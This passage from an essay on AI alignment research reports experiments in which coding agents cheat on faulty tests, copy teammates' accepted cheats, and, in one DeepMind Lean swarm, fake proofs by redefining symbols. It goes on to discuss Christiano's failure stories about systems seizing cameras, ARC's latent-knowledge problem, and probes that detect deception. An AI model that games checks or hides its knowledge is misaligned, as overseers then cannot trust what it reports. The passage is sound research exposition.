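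Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat in later work. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, so most of the effect depended on having seen the cheat in the same conversation.

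In the networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one persistent cheater and labelled nothing as accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It rose only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and Vaid tested only programming problems with a single faulty test.

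Majority voting assumes that agents make errors independently, and the results clearly violate that assumption. If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, a majority would cheat 1.4% of the time. Suppose instead that they work in turn, that every cheat is accepted, and that each later agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing a cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work. A majority then cheats about 10% of the time, more often than one agent alone. This rough estimate combines rates from different experiments, but it shows that voting can make cheating more frequent when agents read one another's work.

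The results also count against Christiano's hope that simple messages would be safe, at least for these models. An accepted cheat in a shared file takes only a few lines of ordinary code and, like one of his attacks, makes many copies fail together. Christiano was thinking of careful people, though, not language models.

These results don't refute the induction, because its first premise is that the starting agent is aligned, and these agents already cheated occasionally. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to meeting that premise. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, which suggests a cheating rate below about 4% in that setting. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that another team found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

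Similar behaviour appeared in an experiment where nobody had planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of Google DeepMind agents that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, which other agents used to learn good technique. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents reported the cheating to the others but, as Vaid notes, lacked the tools to stop it.

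This closely resembles the danger Christiano described, in which habits compete as they pass through a group. The library favored whatever passed the checker, and the fake proofs passed easily. The same problem could arise with successors that are trusted to prove their actions safe, because a formal proof guarantees only the statement it proves.

Agents' influence on each other is harder to measure outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged them without changing what most of them would have done. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

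Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. When a file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2.

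## Worst-case design on paper at the Alignment Research Center

Iterated amplification relies on a person's AI helpers to find out whatever the person needs to know. By 2021 Paul Christiano had concluded that a trained model might know things that no team of helpers could uncover. That year he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to look for a training method without this weakness, working mostly on paper.

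### Looking for a story of failure

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such a system usually depends on what neural networks learn and how they generalise, which is hard to predict. Christiano wants a method that avoids egregious misalignment however those facts turn out. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm or drops it.

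A story is plausible in this sense if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world, even if it's unlikely. This makes the work quick, because imagining one failure is easier than predicting how an algorithm will usually behave, and nobody has to train a model.

Unlike theorists who start from unlimited computing power, Christiano considers the resources a solution needs and rejects any algorithm that would be uncompetitive. His worst-case assumptions make the problem even harder.

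### From human feedback to imitative generalisation

Christiano's first example is a system trained on human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos would get high ratings. But the predictor may model the world better than the raters do. A plan might involve gathering resources in ways the raters can't recognise, then using them to take over the cameras and show a staged scene. That scene can look better than anything the system could really bring about, so the search selects that plan. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, with a human rater in place of the reward signal.

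An obvious remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, as in amplification and debate. Christiano's story of how these methods could fail involves what he calls inaccessible information, meaning facts that a model has learned and uses but that people can't get out of it. Training searches a vast number of possible models of the world and keeps one that predicts the videos well. That model also predicts things no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The search took far more computation than the finished system can do when it answers a question, so assistants can't repeat it in small pieces. Developers who use the model can't tell whether a plan depends on some unseen computer taking over the cameras, but if they refuse to use it, they will fall behind developers who do.

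Rohin Shah asked in the comments what had changed, since people had long doubted that helpers who each knew only one language could produce a good translation. Christiano answered that he had probably always had a story of how amplification might fail, but that until mid-2017 he had thought it might work without many big changes.

In his next proposal, imitative generalisation, training instead searches for a description of the world that people can understand, find plausible, and use to predict the same videos themselves. They could then use the description to work out whether someone had tampered with a camera.

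Christiano argues that this proposal could fail because the best description might be written entirely in terms of atoms. Suppose that description takes a million bits and predicts the videos perfectly well. Explaining which arrangements of atoms amount to a burglar would take another 1,000 bits without improving the predictions. If the search penalises length as Solomonoff induction does, it gives the longer description only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the shorter one, and so drops the explanation that people need.

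Christiano found that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But the problem returns if the model uses any foreign concepts that are simpler than human ones. He went back to revising the proposal.

### How much Christiano expected from theory

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. In *AMA*, a public question session the same year, he gave about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work, and said that most people around him were less hopeful. He attributed his optimism to a "soup of optimistic intuitions". If the search failed, he hoped to learn which simple cases made misalignment seem unavoidable, which he counted as another kind of success.

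He didn't expect theory to be enough. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed at the same time. Even if he found a very good algorithm, he expected later spending on applied work to exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude. Developers would have to write the code, collect the data and measure what the aligned version required, including whether it took 1.01 times as much computing or 101 times. They would also have no proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments and some years in which people had tried and failed to find a flaw.

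One commenter objected that almost any simple training scheme would eventually produce deception, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano compared the failure to a computer that opens a compressed file and starts sending its user's keystrokes to a stranger. Carelessly written software may well do this, but the behaviour is so far from what the programmer wanted that a careful programmer should be able to rule it out. The comparison explains his hope better than it justifies it, because programmers can read the code that opens the file but can't read a large neural network in the same way.

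Other readers doubted that they could learn much about real networks from stories about such simple models, because real networks don't simulate atoms or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, along with much else. He had never seen an alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, so he doubted that a method that failed on simple models would succeed on complicated ones. He accepted that a method might work on simple models and fail on complicated ones, in which case he would move on to the complicated ones later.

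### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 ARC set out its main problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In its central example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the doors and machinery of a vault. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, because it must account for the picture to forecast the video.

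ARC wanted to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers can train it only on cases where people think they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds out what the predictor knows about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

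The translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video would mislead a person. Training may even favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in five, the translator appears to make five mistakes and the simulator none.

ARC tried many ways to favour the translator, but for each one it found a scenario in which the method would fail. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, but translating an alien set of concepts might be more complicated than simulating a person. They could penalise slow reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning takes time, but the translation might take longer. They could give AI assistants to the people who label the cases, but the reporter could then simulate a person with assistants, who would still lack the inaccessible information. ARC also held a contest in early 2022, received 197 proposals and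 paid $274,000 for the most promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

The failures show that good answers on cases people can check are no evidence against a human simulator, though they don't show that training would produce one. This is a more exact version of the worry that a model will tell people what they want to hear. Experimenters can test for it by checking whether a reporter's answers follow the truth or people's beliefs when the two differ.

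### Probes and models trained to give false answers

Experimenters took up the question using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without telling them which statements were true. For a statement and its opposite, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the probe gives to each. Training minimises

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

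The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six language models, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

A year later, Google DeepMind researchers proved that many other features fit this formula just as well as truth does. When they added an irrelevant word to the end of each text, some probes learned to detect that word instead of truth. A probe that tracked what an onlooker would believe, like ARC's human simulator, could also score perfectly.

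Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI ran a more direct test in 2023. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Probes trained on truthful contexts still recovered most of the right answers when Bob appeared, closing 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probes' training. This is good evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. The test was much easier than ARC's problem, though, because the researchers knew all the right answers and nothing in the models' training rewarded hiding them from a probe.

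By 2025, probes could also recognise some deception that nobody had trained into a model so directly. Apollo Research tested them on Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Apollo still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Later that year, "Liars' Bench", which introduced a larger test, reported that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone.

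ARC's problem gave these experimenters a clear target, and without it the quirky models probably would not exist. But the probes draw little on ARC's theory, since researchers had already used similar classifiers for years. None of the results guarantees that a probe's output matches the model's latent knowledge.

### Estimating behaviour from structure

In training, the video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. ARC's next approach was to look for an explanation of why the predicted video usually shows a diamond. If developers had one, they could check whether it also held for a new plan. The check would flag a plan whose video showed a diamond for some other reason, even if no person could see anything wrong.

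ARC doesn't expect people to understand these "heuristic explanations", since each might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves based on its structure, instead of assuming that its behaviour on a sample is typical.

Such estimates often begin by presuming that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

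10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this chance by running the whole system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million, but the result would be very rough because each condition would occur only once on average. Presuming that the conditions are independent can also make the estimate badly wrong. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The estimator therefore needs an explanation that includes any such connection.

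*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, uses the numbers below 2³⁰ to show how far the approach differs from sampling. Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would suggest that about 60% of all the numbers do. ARC's kind of estimate starts from 50%, treats each number as independent, and corrects only for the 100 checked, which gives about 50.000001%. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, implies that over long ranges the split stays almost as close to even as it would for independent coin tosses.

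This caution matters for alignment because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that developers try. That good behavior can't mislead an estimator that never treats those inputs as typical, though the estimator could still be wrong if its explanation left something out.

### Rare outputs and random networks

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related ideas on small language models. They tried to estimate how often a model would pick a given rare word as its top choice for the next word, with true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare case. It did better than plain sampling, which usually found no examples, but worse than searching for inputs that produced the rare word. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the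 team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

Since 2025, ARC has aimed to match random sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most proportional to the network in size, that would let an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time, without assuming that a sample is typical. In the main version, the explanation can come from a source with unlimited computing power. A more practical version requires another algorithm to build the explanation during training, using an amount of computation proportional to that of the training. If the two amounts were equal, the total would double. ARC calls that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe,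 but a company in a close race might not accept it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this standard for one simple case. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic kind of neural network, and theirs was untrained, with random weights. Their algorithm describes how the values in each layer vary across all possible inputs, tracking their averages, how they vary together, and finer measures of how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It computes each layer's description from the previous layer's until it reaches the output.

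For networks of fixed depth, they proved that the best version reaches a given small error in time proportional to the width *n*, while sampling takes time proportional to *n*². In experiments at a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when they used the most detailed description they tried. They compared the methods by counting arithmetic operations, and the existing code is less efficient in running time.

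The theory helped in designing the algorithm. The researchers' analysis of errors led to two corrections, and when they removed these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. With computing equivalent to about 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,700. The algorithm outperformed the other methods tested down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. If developers could estimate such probabilities for a trained model, they could train it to avoid a disaster that had never appeared in testing.

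But the guarantee requires random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantee no longer applied once the weights began to change.

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then invited others to improve the algorithm. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, and entries closed on 17 October 2026. Each entry could use about 2.2 trillion operations per network, enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times. The contest makes ARC's progress easier to measure than most progress in alignment theory, though only on untrained networks.

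### Explaining a trained network

To apply the method to real models, ARC would record structure as training adds it to a network and use that record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. According to the 2026 account, ARC wants to watch the training because examining the finished network might not work. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network were scrambled this way, inspecting its weights would reveal nothing beyond its behavior.

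Much of this plan is still missing. ARC doesn't know how to write down structure in general, and says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It can't yet fully explain even very small trained networks. It has also given lower priority to the original idea of spotting a diamond that appears for the wrong reason, because nobody has turned it into an exact conjecture.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the plan. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that some behaviour has no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. An explanation has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it can't reveal deception. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts to accept. He also worried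 about explanations that appeal to goals. "A competent system is trying to make the camera show a diamond" explains video of a diamond equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

ARC gave a bolder answer to the first problem in 2026. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This test is clearer than what ARC had before, and it makes the task much larger. ARC also said its plan does not guarantee that an aligned system will align the systems it builds. Such a system would need good alignment methods, just as people do.

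### Does worst-case theory ignore helpful structure?

ARC acknowledges that its method may completely miss approaches that exploit important structure in realistic models. A critic developed this point in the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Real networks probably have special features, such as rough symmetries or parts that depend on one another only in shallow layers. Physicists made progress on magnets by noticing patterns in real materials and building mathematics around them. The critic doubted that they would have got far by analysing every conceivable magnet-like system. A theory that relies on a feature of real systems need not be fragile if the feature survives small changes and its loss would be obvious.

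ARC conceded part of this in its reply, agreeing that it had focused too much on one narrow way of formalising explanations, and said its research had since become less specific. But it defended looking for a mathematical account instead of a story that people can follow, partly because conventional interpretability research had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. The critic answered that judging research by its practical results would have denied Darwin any credit until somebody bred better crops.

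The critic's argument is persuasive about where to look for theory. ARC's later work partly answers it, since the explanations are meant to capture whatever structure training creates, and ARC expects them to outperform sampling by the most where there is a lot of structure. But its clearest successes so far are with random networks, which have the least structure to exploit.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that they can be found without much more difficulty than it takes to train the networks. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and considers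 ARC's approach the best single backup. He also writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
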